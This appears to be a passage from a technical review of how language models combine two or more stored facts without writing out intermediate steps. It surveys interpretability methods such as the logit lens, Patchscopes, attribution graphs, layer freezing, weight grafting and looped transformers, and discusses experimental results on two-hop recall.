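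This is evidence that ordinary web text gives a model little practice at following a link from one fact to another, even in the easiest case. A failure to store a second copy of a fact in the upper layers can't explain the result, since the model doesn't have to store the facts at all. But 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens are modest by current standards, and the large open models in the *ImplicitHop* tests had little trouble with short chains of invented facts in a prompt.

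*Physics of Language Models* recommends putting simple two-hop examples into pretraining early, well before the trillionth token, so that the skill develops while the model is still acquiring knowledge. Earlier work in the same series supports part of this advice. Transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned to follow chains of facts in a prompt almost perfectly when their training data contained examples of the task. None of the 64 runs compared adding such examples to web data early with adding them late.

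## Tracing the two lookups inside the network

Wang and colleagues explain small transformers' failure to combine facts by where the facts are stored. A two-hop question needs the second fact in the upper layers, but ordinary training may store it only in the lower ones. Scoring a model's answers can't test this explanation or show how the model reached a correct answer. Researchers therefore read the hidden states the model produces on the way to its answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes. This requires access to the network's internals, so outsiders can do it only with open-weight models.

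### Reading hidden states and replacing them

A model should complete the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Lula". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. Once the model has processed the song's title, it has enough information to identify him, so the hidden state at the title's last token is a natural place to look for his name.

The simplest way to read the state is with the logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used for filler tokens. It applies the network's final step to the state, rescaling the vector and multiplying it by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. If "Stevie" scores highly at layer 20, the state there already points towards his name. A low score is less informative, since lower layers may represent him in a form that the final step can't decode.

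*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a method that uses the model to interpret its own hidden states. The researcher copies the hidden state into a second run, where it replaces the placeholder "x" at the end of a prompt listing a few names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung). The model may then describe Stevie Wonder. This method can find names in early layers where the logit lens finds nothing. But the copied state then passes through more layers, which could derive Stevie Wonder's name from a state that held only the song's title and the idea of a singer. A successful reading therefore shows that the model can get the name from the state, but doesn't show that the state already contained it.

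Neither method shows that the model uses the name to answer the question. To test this, researchers use patching: they copy a hidden state from one run into another and let the second run continue. If they copy the state for "Superstition" into a run that asks for the mother of the singer of "Thriller", the model might name Stevie Wonder's mother instead of Michael Jackson's. That would show that the state affects the answer, but the state may represent the song rather than the singer. A stricter test copies the state from a different Stevie Wonder song, which should leave the answer unchanged if the state represents the singer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a test of this kind on a small model, with random noise as a control to confirm that the state at that position affects the answer.

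### Stronger evidence for the first lookup

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two lookups separately in three Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". (Some of the same researchers later built SOCRATES.)

To find the first lookup, they used the logit lens on x, the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity:

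recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W)

Here W is the matrix from the network's final step, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and they used the value for the first token of the bridge entity's name. They checked how often this recall score was higher for the real prompt than for an altered one. They changed either the song, for example to "Thriller", or the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model did not identify the singer, the score should be higher for the real prompt about half the time.

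The test for the second lookup asks whether the model uses the bridge entity once it has found it. If it does, a stronger representation of Stevie Wonder should make its answer more like the one it gives to the single-fact prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues measured the similarity with a consistency score:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop and single-fact prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is larger the more they differ. They nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and checked whether consistency rose as well. Again, chance is 50%, which they confirmed on a network with random weights. The table gives the result at each model's best layer.

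| How often the score rose | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First lookup, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second lookup | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The row in which the relation changed is the better evidence for the first lookup, because that comparison keeps the song's title the same. The title alone may lead the model to recall the singer, regardless of the question.

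The 71% for the smallest model also needs careful interpretation because it comes from layer 31, the last one. A hidden state in the last layer can't affect later tokens, so the model can't use a name that appears only there to find the mother. The logit lens there just gives the probability that "Stevie" would be the next word.

Larger models did better at the first lookup but not at the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow as GPT-3 models grew.

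In the 7-billion-parameter model, both tests succeeded on the same prompt at most 46% of the time when the song changed, against 25% by chance. This adds little to the separate results, because if the two tests were independent, both would still succeed about 45% of the time (0.71 × 0.64).

Success rates varied widely between types of prompt. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, changing the anthem gave success rates of at least 92% for the first lookup in all three models, and the second lookup succeeded at least 82% of the time. The bridge entity in these prompts is a country, and countries also gave the best scores on SOCRATES. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 prompt types passed a fairly demanding threshold of 64% for both tests together.

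These figures measure how often a nudge pushed the answer in the expected direction, not how far, regardless of whether the model's answer was right. They are good evidence that these models have a two-step route, but they can't show that it determined any particular answer. The tests may also miss lookups that happen in other ways, because they examine one layer at a time and only one possible route.

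### Finding the bridge too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, compared questions that models got right with questions they got wrong despite knowing both facts. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They first removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of". They then used Patchscopes on six models from the Llama and Pythia families, at the end of the song's title and at the last word of the prompt.

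The table shows how often they could read each name in two of these models, and the average layer at which it first appeared. The smaller model has 32 layers and the larger one has 80.

| | Bridge, at the end of the title | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, answered correctly | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, answered wrongly | 46%, layer 11.9 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
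| Llama 3 70B, answered correctly | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, answered wrongly | 57%, layer 29.2 | 50%, layer 35.9 |

The bridge appears before the answer, as it should if the model looks up one fact and then the other. It is readable almost as often when the model gets the question wrong as when it gets it right, so many failures must happen after the model has retrieved the bridge, John Lennon.

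Biran and colleagues think the model sometimes identifies him too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his wife. The averages give this some support, since the bridge appeared later on wrongly answered questions in four of the six models. But the difference was large only in Llama 3 8B, and in the other two models the bridge appeared slightly earlier.

They also checked whether information moves from the title to the end of the prompt. Attention knockout stops the last word from attending to the title in seven consecutive layers. If the answer changes, it depended on information at the title's position, but that information could be the title itself rather than John Lennon, since the block hides both. Attention knockout and two ways of reading the bridge at the last word together found signs of this movement in 78–97% of correctly answered questions.

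Back-patching is the more direct test of their explanation. The researchers record a hidden state in a later layer, run the same prompt again and insert the state at the same position in an earlier layer. The state then passes through the layers in between a second time, much as in a looped transformer. If the first lookup originally produced John Lennon too late in the network, enough layers now remain to look up his wife.

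Depending on the model, back-patching could correct 32–66% of the wrong answers when applied at the end of the title and 36–62% when applied at the last word. An answer counted as corrected if at least one pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and the researchers knew which pair worked only by checking the answer. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve with a rule for choosing the layers, and some of the corrections may be due to luck. Counting how often at least one pair produces a particular wrong name, such as another musician's wife, would show how many.

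Even so, the result is hard to explain if the model lacks the ability to answer, because the right answer comes out when some of the existing layers run again, with nothing new added to the network. *Patchscopes* had already tried a similar repair, which moves the state likely to hold the first answer to where the second lookup needs it, but only 46 questions met the conditions for that test.

### From Dallas to Austin

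The clearest demonstration that a model uses the bridge entity comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. After grouping related features by hand, they found a route in which "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin". They also found a shortcut that didn't go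 through "Texas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

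A model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin shouldn't answer "Sacramento", since the prompt still contains "Dallas". The swap therefore shows that the model can look up the capital from an intermediate state while answering. It doesn't show how much the memorised link contributes without intervention, because the researchers chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features.

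The SOCRATES filter would almost certainly have excluded this question, because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. The filter therefore removes some real two-step lookups along with the shortcuts.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, describe the same combination in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. The graph for a similar prompt contained both the Texas step and direct paths from Dallas to Austin. They note that a graph shows what happened on one prompt, not a general method the model applies to all such questions. Anthropic's researchers also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successful ones. The Dallas result therefore shows that two-step lookup happens, but not how often.

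### Following a new fact through the network

All of this work studied facts learned in pretraining, so the researchers couldn't know when or where the network stored them. Feng and colleagues instead taught a model new facts and compared its weights before and after. Their main model was a late pretraining checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, which has 32 layers.

They used two datasets, each with 20 invented people paired at random with 20 real cities. In one, the new fact comes first in the chain. For example, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and must name the language spoken in his city. In the other, the new fact comes second. For example, the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and must name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Balesni and colleagues had tested only new facts that came first.

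Feng and colleagues score the model by the rank of the right answer among the 20 possible answers. The best rank is 0, and guessing gives an average of 9.5. After training, the average rank was 0.00 when the new fact came first and 1.80 when it came second.

Rank is more sensitive than accuracy because it improves when the right answer moves from fifteenth place to third, but it can't be converted into accuracy. Over 20 questions, a model could average 1.80 by ranking the right answer first on 18 and near the bottom on the other two, or without ever ranking it first. The ranking also excludes words outside the list, even though the model might assign them a higher probability. Only an average of 0 is unambiguous, and it shows only that the right answer beat the other 19 on the list for every question.

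#### Three scores

Feng and colleagues sort the components a model uses to apply a new fact into three groups. A component is an MLP or an attention head at a particular layer and token position. Informative components store the fact, such as the link from John Doe to Tokyo. Upstream components process the prompt so that the stored fact is retrieved, and downstream components use it to produce the answer, here by going from Tokyo to Japanese.

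Each component gets a score for each role. Let R be the log-probability that the original model gives the right answer, and let R[a ← b] be the same quantity after replacing a with b. For a given component, w is its weights, z its input, y its output and f the calculation it performs. A prime marks the fine-tuned version.

The informative score is

I = R[w ← w′] − R

One test gives a single component its fine-tuned weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the right answer becomes more likely, that component's weights store something that helps produce it.

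The downstream score is

D = R[y ← f(z′, w)] − R

Here the component keeps its original weights but receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model, and its new output goes into the original network. A high score means the component could already turn the new information into something that helps the answer. For example, an MLP that linked Tokyo to Japanese before fine-tuning would score high once its input contained Tokyo.

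Upstream components are harder to identify, because they do the same thing before and after fine-tuning. What changes is how much their output matters to the layers above. The upstream score is

U = (R[L ← L′] − R[L ← L′, y ← y*]) − (R − R[y ← y*])

where L is the weights of all later layers and y* is the component's average output over the dataset, which removes anything specific to the prompt. Each bracket measures how much the right answer suffers when the average replaces the real output. Suppose the log-probability falls by 0.1 with the original later layers and by 0.8 with the fine-tuned ones. The upstream score is then 0.7, because the later layers now depend on this component to reach the new fact.

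Calculating these scores exactly would take separate runs for every component, so Feng and colleagues estimate them from gradients, which say how fast R changes as a value changes:

R[v ← v₁] − R[v ← v₂] ≈ (∂R/∂v)(v₁ − v₂)

For the informative score, this becomes (∂R/∂w)(w′ − w), which can be calculated for all components at once with one forward and one backward pass. The downstream score takes three forward passes and one backward pass. The upstream score is still too slow to calculate this way, so a close substitute takes its gradient from the whole fine-tuned model instead of replacing only the later layers. These estimates are reliable for small changes, but they can miss effects that appear only when a value changes a lot.

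#### Where the components are

The high scores fall in two places, and the role of each place depends on which fact is new.

| | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Early and middle MLPs, at the entity named in the question | Informative | Upstream |
| Late layers, at the last token | Downstream | Informative |

This is what two successive lookups would produce. The lower layers find the city and the upper layers find what the question asks about it, whichever of the two facts the model has just learned. (One figure caption in the paper puts the second lookup in the early and middle MLPs, but the text and the experiments below put it in the late layers.)

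According to the scores, the network stores the new fact at both parts of the name, "John" and "Doe", whereas Biran and colleagues read only the last token. Some of the new information is in late attention heads as well as MLPs, although researchers usually treat attention as moving facts rather than storing them.

### Early and late layers support different conclusions

If the lower layers handle the first lookup, as the scores suggest, a fact stored only in the upper layers should be useless as the first step of a chain. Feng and colleagues tested this without relying on gradient estimates, by freezing some layers during fine-tuning so that the model had to store the new facts in the others. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

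| Layers frozen | New fact first: recall | New fact first: two-hop | New fact second: recall | New fact second: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still recalled where John Doe lived but mostly couldn't use the fact to work out his city's language. With the last eight layers frozen instead, it could still use new facts as the first step but did badly when they were the second step.

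This is strong evidence that the two lookups happen in different layers, because it comes from changing where the model can learn. It also shows a limit of checking recall, since a model can state a fact perfectly even when the fact is stored where one of the two lookups can't reach it.

Freezing the first 24 layers even improved the two-hop rank from 1.80 to 0.50 when the new fact was the second hop. The model presumably stored the facts more firmly in the upper layers because it couldn't store them in the frozen ones. Balesni and colleagues had little success with a similar idea, but they were trying to make Llama combine two invented facts.

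To find where ordinary fine-tuning stores new facts, the researchers also trained all the layers and then restored some to their original weights. Restoring the first 24 layers worsened the recall rank from 0.00 to 5.10 for facts about where people lived, and to 0.95 for facts about mayors. Restoring the last eight barely affected recall. Fine-tuning evidently stores most of a fact in the lower layers, and enough of a copy in the upper layers to support some two-hop answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that anyone editing a fact in a model should change it throughout the network.

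The results depend heavily on the learning rate. At 0.000003, OLMo learned the facts and could use them in two-hop questions. At 0.00001, it learned the facts just as well but was much worse at using them. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B also showed both kinds of two-hop success, but the effects were weaker and each needed its own settings.

### Facts before implications

Feng and colleagues also asked how a model develops a second lookup that works on facts it hasn't learned yet. They hypothesise that this happens when the model trains on an implication of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model learns that a person lives in Tokyo and then trains on the statement that people in this person's city speak Japanese. It can predict "Japanese" by memorising the new statement, or by retrieving "Tokyo" and learning to get from "Tokyo" to "Japanese". If it hasn't yet learned where the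 person lives, it can only memorise the statement.

To test this, they invented a relation between cities and animals. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" is a fact and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger" is its implication. They trained OLMo on facts and implications about 80 people in three orders: facts first, implications first, or both mixed together. In each case, the model saw every sentence eight times. They then taught each model only the "dax" facts about 20 new people and tested it on the corresponding "wug" implications.

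The models learned the training sentences equally well in all three orders, but the model that saw every implication before any of the facts was much worse at drawing conclusions about the new people. The right animals still moved up its ranking somewhat, and Feng and colleagues say that some other mechanism must also contribute. In the other three models, the order mattered less, and under some settings it made little difference.

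The experiment shows that two models can learn the same sentences and still differ in what they infer from new ones. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, where facts and their implications appear many times in no particular order. Pretraining most resembles the mixed condition, which worked.

#### Moving the second lookup to another model

If the facts come first, the weight changes from the later training on implications should contain the new lookup. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding those changes to a different model, which they call weight grafting. They trained one copy of OLMo on the "dax" facts and then on the implications, and saved the weights after each stage. They trained another copy on counterfactual facts, which assigned the same people to other cities. The graft is

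W(graft) = W(other facts) + [W(facts, then implications) − W(facts)]

If the difference in brackets contains only memorised sentences, the grafted model should give each person's original animal. If it contains a lookup from cities to animals, the model should give the animal of the person's new city. As a control, the researchers trained a fresh copy of OLMo on the implications alone and grafted the resulting changes.

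| | Animal of the new city | Original animal |
|---|---|---|
| Other facts, no graft | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With the control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 |

These are again average ranks. The graft made the model good at drawing conclusions that appeared in neither copy's training data, while the control mostly transferred memorised answers. The 3.30 suggests that the real graft also contained some memorised answers. The grafts in the other models contained more.

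The transferred ability was probably quite specific. The new people in the ordering experiment had the same cities as the people in training, and the grafted model also dealt with familiar cities. Training on implications may therefore have taught the model which animal goes with each city, in a form the second lookup can use, rather than a general skill of combining facts. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that the second fact is the one that needs practice. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) extends the method by choosing at each token which components use fine-tuned weights, so an experimenter can test a fact's contribution at the person's name separately from its contribution at the end of the prompt.

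### Whether the lookups follow layer order

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models generally work through a chain of facts layer by layer. They point out that most of the evidence comes from two-hop questions, and tested chains of up to four real facts in GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They used Patchscopes on questions the models answered correctly, looking for the first layer at which they could read each entity.

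On four-fact chains in Llama, the final answer was readable at the last word from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity was readable at the subject of the question only from layer 5.6. This order should be impossible if the model needed the bridge to find the answer. The table shows how often it occurred among questions where both entities were readable.

| Facts in the chain | Questions | Answer readable before first bridge |
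|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

On average, the two-hop questions still follow the expected order, with the bridge at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. Liu and colleagues therefore report no inversion there, but they counted it in more than a third of individual questions. Biran and colleagues' averages could also have hidden inversions in individual questions.

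Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many related entities at once, at several positions in the prompt, and that attention in the upper layers selects the one that answers the question. An answer recalled early can influence the model's choice before it has worked through the chain. On this view, back-patching helps by strengthening the early recall of the answer, rather than by giving the model more time to use a bridge entity it recalled late.

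The evidence for this is mixed, because no single model clearly shows both an early answer and an effect of the early signal on the final answer. To test for that effect, the researchers replaced individual hidden states with states from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, interfering with the lower layers at the end of the prompt did more damage than interfering at the subject, especially on long chains. In Llama it did much less. But the answer most clearly appeared before the first bridge in Llama. In GPT-J, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5 on average for four-fact chains, which is the expected order.

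The layer where an answer first appears is also a fragile measure. Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and a common answer such as a country may turn up there by chance. A single chance match is enough to make the answer seem to appear early. Liu and colleagues tried to remove such cases by keeping only the generated text most similar to the question. The inversion on four-fact chains remained, but under one filter the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to less than 0.2.

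A model could also produce real inversions by remembering a direct link between the subject and the answer. The researchers checked that the models knew every fact in a chain, but that does not rule out such a link. Liu and colleagues treat these shortcuts as part of the behaviour they want to explain. That is reasonable for a general account of how models answer, but it makes the result less informative about how a model combines facts when it has no shortcut.

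Feng and colleagues' freezing experiment avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on reading hidden states and no document could have linked their invented people to the answers. It supports layer order for two-hop questions with one new fact. Whether longer chains work the same way is still open. Researchers could use the same method to find out, teaching a model one invented fact at a chosen place in a four-fact chain and freezing different layers in turn to see which ones the answer depends on.

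## Why known facts fail to combine, and what helps

A model can have both facts stored, identify the bridge entity and still give the wrong answer. Back-patching corrects some of these answers without adding any knowledge, so at least some failures come from how the network uses stored facts. Researchers have suggested four main explanations, each with its own predictions about when models fail and what would help.

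### Four explanations

The storage explanation is that the network stores the second fact only in layers that the computation has already passed by the time it identifies the bridge entity. If so, whether the model fails should depend on the second fact, because the lower layers can always supply the first. Running the same layers twice should also help. But storage order can't be the only obstacle, because Llama stayed near chance at combining two invented facts even when Balesni and colleagues tried to force it to store them in the right order.

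Balesni and colleagues suspect instead that the bridge entity is in the wrong form. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" the likely next word. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to find a city from the vector for "Hay" as an input word. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and learning each fact separately does not train it to do this. If this explanation is right, a model may fail even when researchers can read the bridge entity in its hidden states, and converting the bridge into input form, as the model does when it writes the name down, should help.

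A third possibility is that the model gets too little practice at combining facts. In the same experiment, each practised bridge entity appeared in two single facts and one two-hop fact, or 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of 7.2 in their main run. Real data can be as sparse as the data in this experiment. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites an estimate of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of real-world questions. This explanation is compatible with the other two, since practice may work by putting a copy of the fact in the upper layers or by making the two forms of the bridge match.

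The last explanation is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits it to problems in the complexity class TC⁰ when it answers without intermediate tokens. If this is the cause, accuracy should fall as chains get longer and rise as layers are added. Depth alone can't explain failures on two-hop questions, because eight-layer networks answer them perfectly when both facts are practised. Balesni and colleagues also doubt that the theoretical limit matters much in practice for models with more than a hundred blocks.

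### A network that fails on the second fact

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the most detailed study of these failures, uses an eight-layer model and the same data design as Wang and colleagues. After 3.5 million training steps, the model answered every new question correctly when it had practised both facts, and more than 80% when it had practised only the second. When it had not practised the second fact, it scored close to zero, whether or not it had practised the first.

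The researchers first asked why an unpractised first fact does so little harm. Suppose Michelle is both Barack's wife and Craig's sister, and the question is when Barack's wife was born. They replaced the hidden state for "Barack's wife" with the one the network produces for "Craig's sister" after layer 5. If the network represents Michelle the same way for both descriptions, the answer should still be 1964. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so that the model couldn't succeed by using an answer it had already worked out.

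Early in training, this swap usually made the model's answer wrong. Swaps between practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned to answer new questions that combined two practised facts. Swaps that used an unpractised fact began to work later, and the model also learned later to answer questions with an unpractised first fact. The matching times suggest that the model can use an unpractised first fact once that fact leads to the usual representation of the bridge entity.

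The second fact fails for a different reason. When the model answers a single-fact question about Michelle's birth year, the lower layers find 1964, and the upper layers only turn this finished answer into an output. Two tests support this:

- The researchers fitted one matrix to predict the final hidden state from the state after layer 5. It worked almost perfectly on single facts it had not been fitted to, but much less well on two-hop questions.
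- They stopped the last position from attending to the entity in layers 6–8, which barely affected single-fact answers. Blocking attention to the bridge position in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

Learning Michelle's birth year as a single fact therefore does not train the upper layers to look it up. The paper presents this as a difference between mapping and reasoning, but it is hard to distinguish from the storage explanation, because a network whose upper layers have no copy of the fact would behave the same way.

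#### Training the upper layers on hidden states

One remedy was to train the upper layers (6–8) on the unpractised facts, using hidden states as input instead of words. The researchers collected the states that represented each entity and relation in the two-hop training questions, paired them to match the unpractised facts, and trained these layers to give the right answers. This took 7,750 further steps, used no new two-hop examples, and substantially improved accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact. But it also put the missing facts into the upper layers, so the storage explanation predicts this improvement too.

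A variant in the appendix trained the top four layers on all the single facts, using ordinary word vectors as input. Accuracy rose to almost 100% when only the second fact was unpractised, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first was unpractised, and reached only 4% when both were. Evidently, giving the upper layers a copy of the facts is not enough, because the first lookup must also produce the bridge in a form those layers can use. This may be why forcing the layer order did not help Llama, which had to combine two new facts.

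#### Running the same layers twice

The other remedy was to replace the eight separate layers with four that run twice. The facts are then available to both lookups, and the network has to accept hidden states and word vectors in the same layers. The looped model scored 97% when only the second fact was unpractised and 84% when both were. (The appendix gives a lower score of about 60% for two unpractised facts. It also reports that looped models with more layers do better, so the two figures may come from models of different depths.)

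It also worked on real facts in English. The researchers took these from a dense part of Wikidata around 100 well-connected people, because most real facts combine into too few two-hop questions for this kind of training. The looped GPT-2-style model scored 79% with an unpractised second fact and 66% with two unpractised facts. Guessing the most common answer for each pair of relations would have scored at most 20%.

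### Comparing new first and second facts

The table compares these results with those from pretrained models. For the pretrained models, a "new" fact is an invented one taught by fine-tuning. For the small model, it is a fact that appeared in training only on its own.

| Study | New fact | How the model learned it | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Both | Fine-tuning of four pretrained models | Accuracy | Chance |
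| Balesni and colleagues | First | Fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | About 20% |
| Feng and colleagues | First | Fine-tuning of OLMo 7B | Average rank among 20 answers | 0.00 (guessing: 9.5) |
| Feng and colleagues | Second | Fine-tuning of OLMo 7B | Average rank among 20 answers | 1.80 (guessing: 9.5) |
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | First | Training from scratch | Accuracy | Over 80% |
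| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | Second | Training from scratch | Accuracy | Near 0% |
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | Both | Training from scratch | Accuracy | Near 0% |

The successes with a new first fact are consistent with one another. Llama could use a new fact about someone's favourite programming language because it already knew who created Scala, and pretraining had probably given it practice at using such facts. This explanation also fits the failures with two new facts. It doesn't fit OLMo's 1.80 with a new second fact, where the small model suggests OLMo should have failed.

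Part of the difference may come from measuring OLMo by average rank and the small model by accuracy. OLMo's average rank of 1.80 is compatible with low accuracy, and the small model could weakly favour the right answer among its 2,000 entities even with accuracy near zero. Measuring accuracy in OLMo and rank in the small model would show how much this matters.

But rank scoring can't account for OLMo's success when Feng and colleagues froze the first 24 layers. The average rank was 0.50, where 0 is first place. Each answer that misses first place adds at least 1 to the total, so at least half the right answers must have come first, against 5% by guessing. Freezing those layers forced the new facts into the upper ones, so the model succeeded as the storage explanation predicts. This shows that a pretrained model can use a new second fact if the fact is stored in the upper layers.

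Ordinary fine-tuning also put a partial copy of the new facts in OLMo's upper layers, while the small model's upper layers seem to have held almost none of its unpractised facts. Pretraining may explain the difference, if OLMo had already learned to look up facts about cities in its upper layers and fine-tuning adjusted those lookups. But OLMo is also far larger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining and size.

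The kind of bridge entity may also matter. The bridge was real, such as Tokyo or Scala, in all the successful tests of pretrained models in the table, but it was an invented person when both facts were new. One could test this by teaching a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo's mayor is Jane Roe, then asking who the mayor of John Doe's city is. If the model succeeded, the earlier failure would be due to the unfamiliar bridge rather than to having two new facts.

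Related evidence suggests that a model can know a fact without being able to use it equally well in every inference. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support generalisation beyond their own recall, from inert facts, which a model can recall but can't generalise from on a given task. The best predictor of whether a fact would support generalisation was whether a simple linear method could read it from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. This was a better predictor than recall, and it remained predictive after the researchers controlled for recall, how often the subject appeared and the size of the relation. The task was statistical generalisation rather than two-hop deduction, but the result suggests that how a model represents a fact after pretraining matters as well as how often the fact's subject appears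 in the text.

### When looping is not enough

Looping does not fully solve the problem, which suggests that storage is only part of it. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two separate sets of 500 invented entities. A plain looped model learned all the single facts in both sets but saw two-hop examples from only one. It then scored 71.1% on new questions about that set and 8.3% on new questions about the other.

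After the first loop, the model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both sets. But the cosine similarity between the hidden state and that entity's word vector was only 0.33 for the practised set and 0.27 for the other, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Fu and colleagues then changed the hidden state between the loops, without any further training:

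new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × word vector of the likeliest entity

Accuracy on the unpractised set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both sets approached 100% with α at about 0.5. This is the best evidence for the representation explanation, because the change added no facts or layers. The second lookup could already find the answer when it received the bridge in the form of an input word.

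The plain looped model did much worse here than in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. One reason may be that half of the facts here were unpractised and involved entities that never appeared in a two-hop example. In the other study, only 5% of the facts were unpractised, and their entities usually appeared in other examples. The looped model in that study also had bridge states that matched the corresponding word vectors more closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.68. The model with the closer match used unpractised facts better, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

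DiscoLoop builds the repair into the architecture. After each loop except the last, it adds a mixture of word vectors to the hidden state, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. It scored nearly 100% on both sets of symbols. When the facts and questions were in English, it scored about 95% on the unpractised set, while an ordinary model without loops scored almost zero. Fu and colleagues also trained 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, against 49.3 for a plain looped model. The gain is small and none of the benchmarks is a two-hop test, so this result is little evidence about combining facts in ordinary language models.

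A good match between states also seems to explain why some plain looped models work. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined models that Kohli and colleagues had trained to follow long chains. The bridge entities became readable in the order of the chain. On ten-hop questions, when the part of a hidden state that identified one entity was replaced with the part that identified another, the later bridges and the final answer changed. When the replacement represented the same entity but came from a different relation, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases.

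### Longer chains and the limits of depth

Fixed depth limits models more on longer chains of facts. Kohli and colleagues trained four-layer looped models on such chains, adding longer ones only after a model had learned the shorter ones. A model that ran its layers six times learned chains of up to 13 facts, and one that ran them eight times learned chains of up to 16. Varying the number of loops during training raised the limit to 22. All these models had the same number of layers for storing facts, so the improvement came from how they used those layers.

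Running more loops at test time helped further, letting the six-loop model follow chains of 17 facts and the eight-loop model chains of 24, both longer than any they had trained on. But after a certain number of loops, the models became less confident in the right answer. Kohli and colleagues call this overthinking. It affected chains of every length but did more harm on long ones, where the models were less confident to begin with.

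Looping may also reduce how much training a model needs, which Yao and colleagues found to grow steeply with chain length in ordinary models. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), models trained on 100,000 or 140,000 three-hop questions about invented people learned faster and scored better with more loops than without any. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) offers some theoretical support, proving that a looped transformer with a single layer can solve a chain-following problem called p-hop at close to the minimum depth. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

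Storing more facts can also leave a model less depth for combining them. Massoli and colleagues trained small eight-loop models on biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people, then measured how soon single facts became readable. The models reached 95% of their final readability after 48%, 69% and 84% of their loops, respectively. A model that retrieves the first fact this late has few loops left to retrieve the second. But the delay largely disappeared when they trained the models to give the answer after every loop, so it resulted from the training method and is not an unavoidable result of storing more facts.

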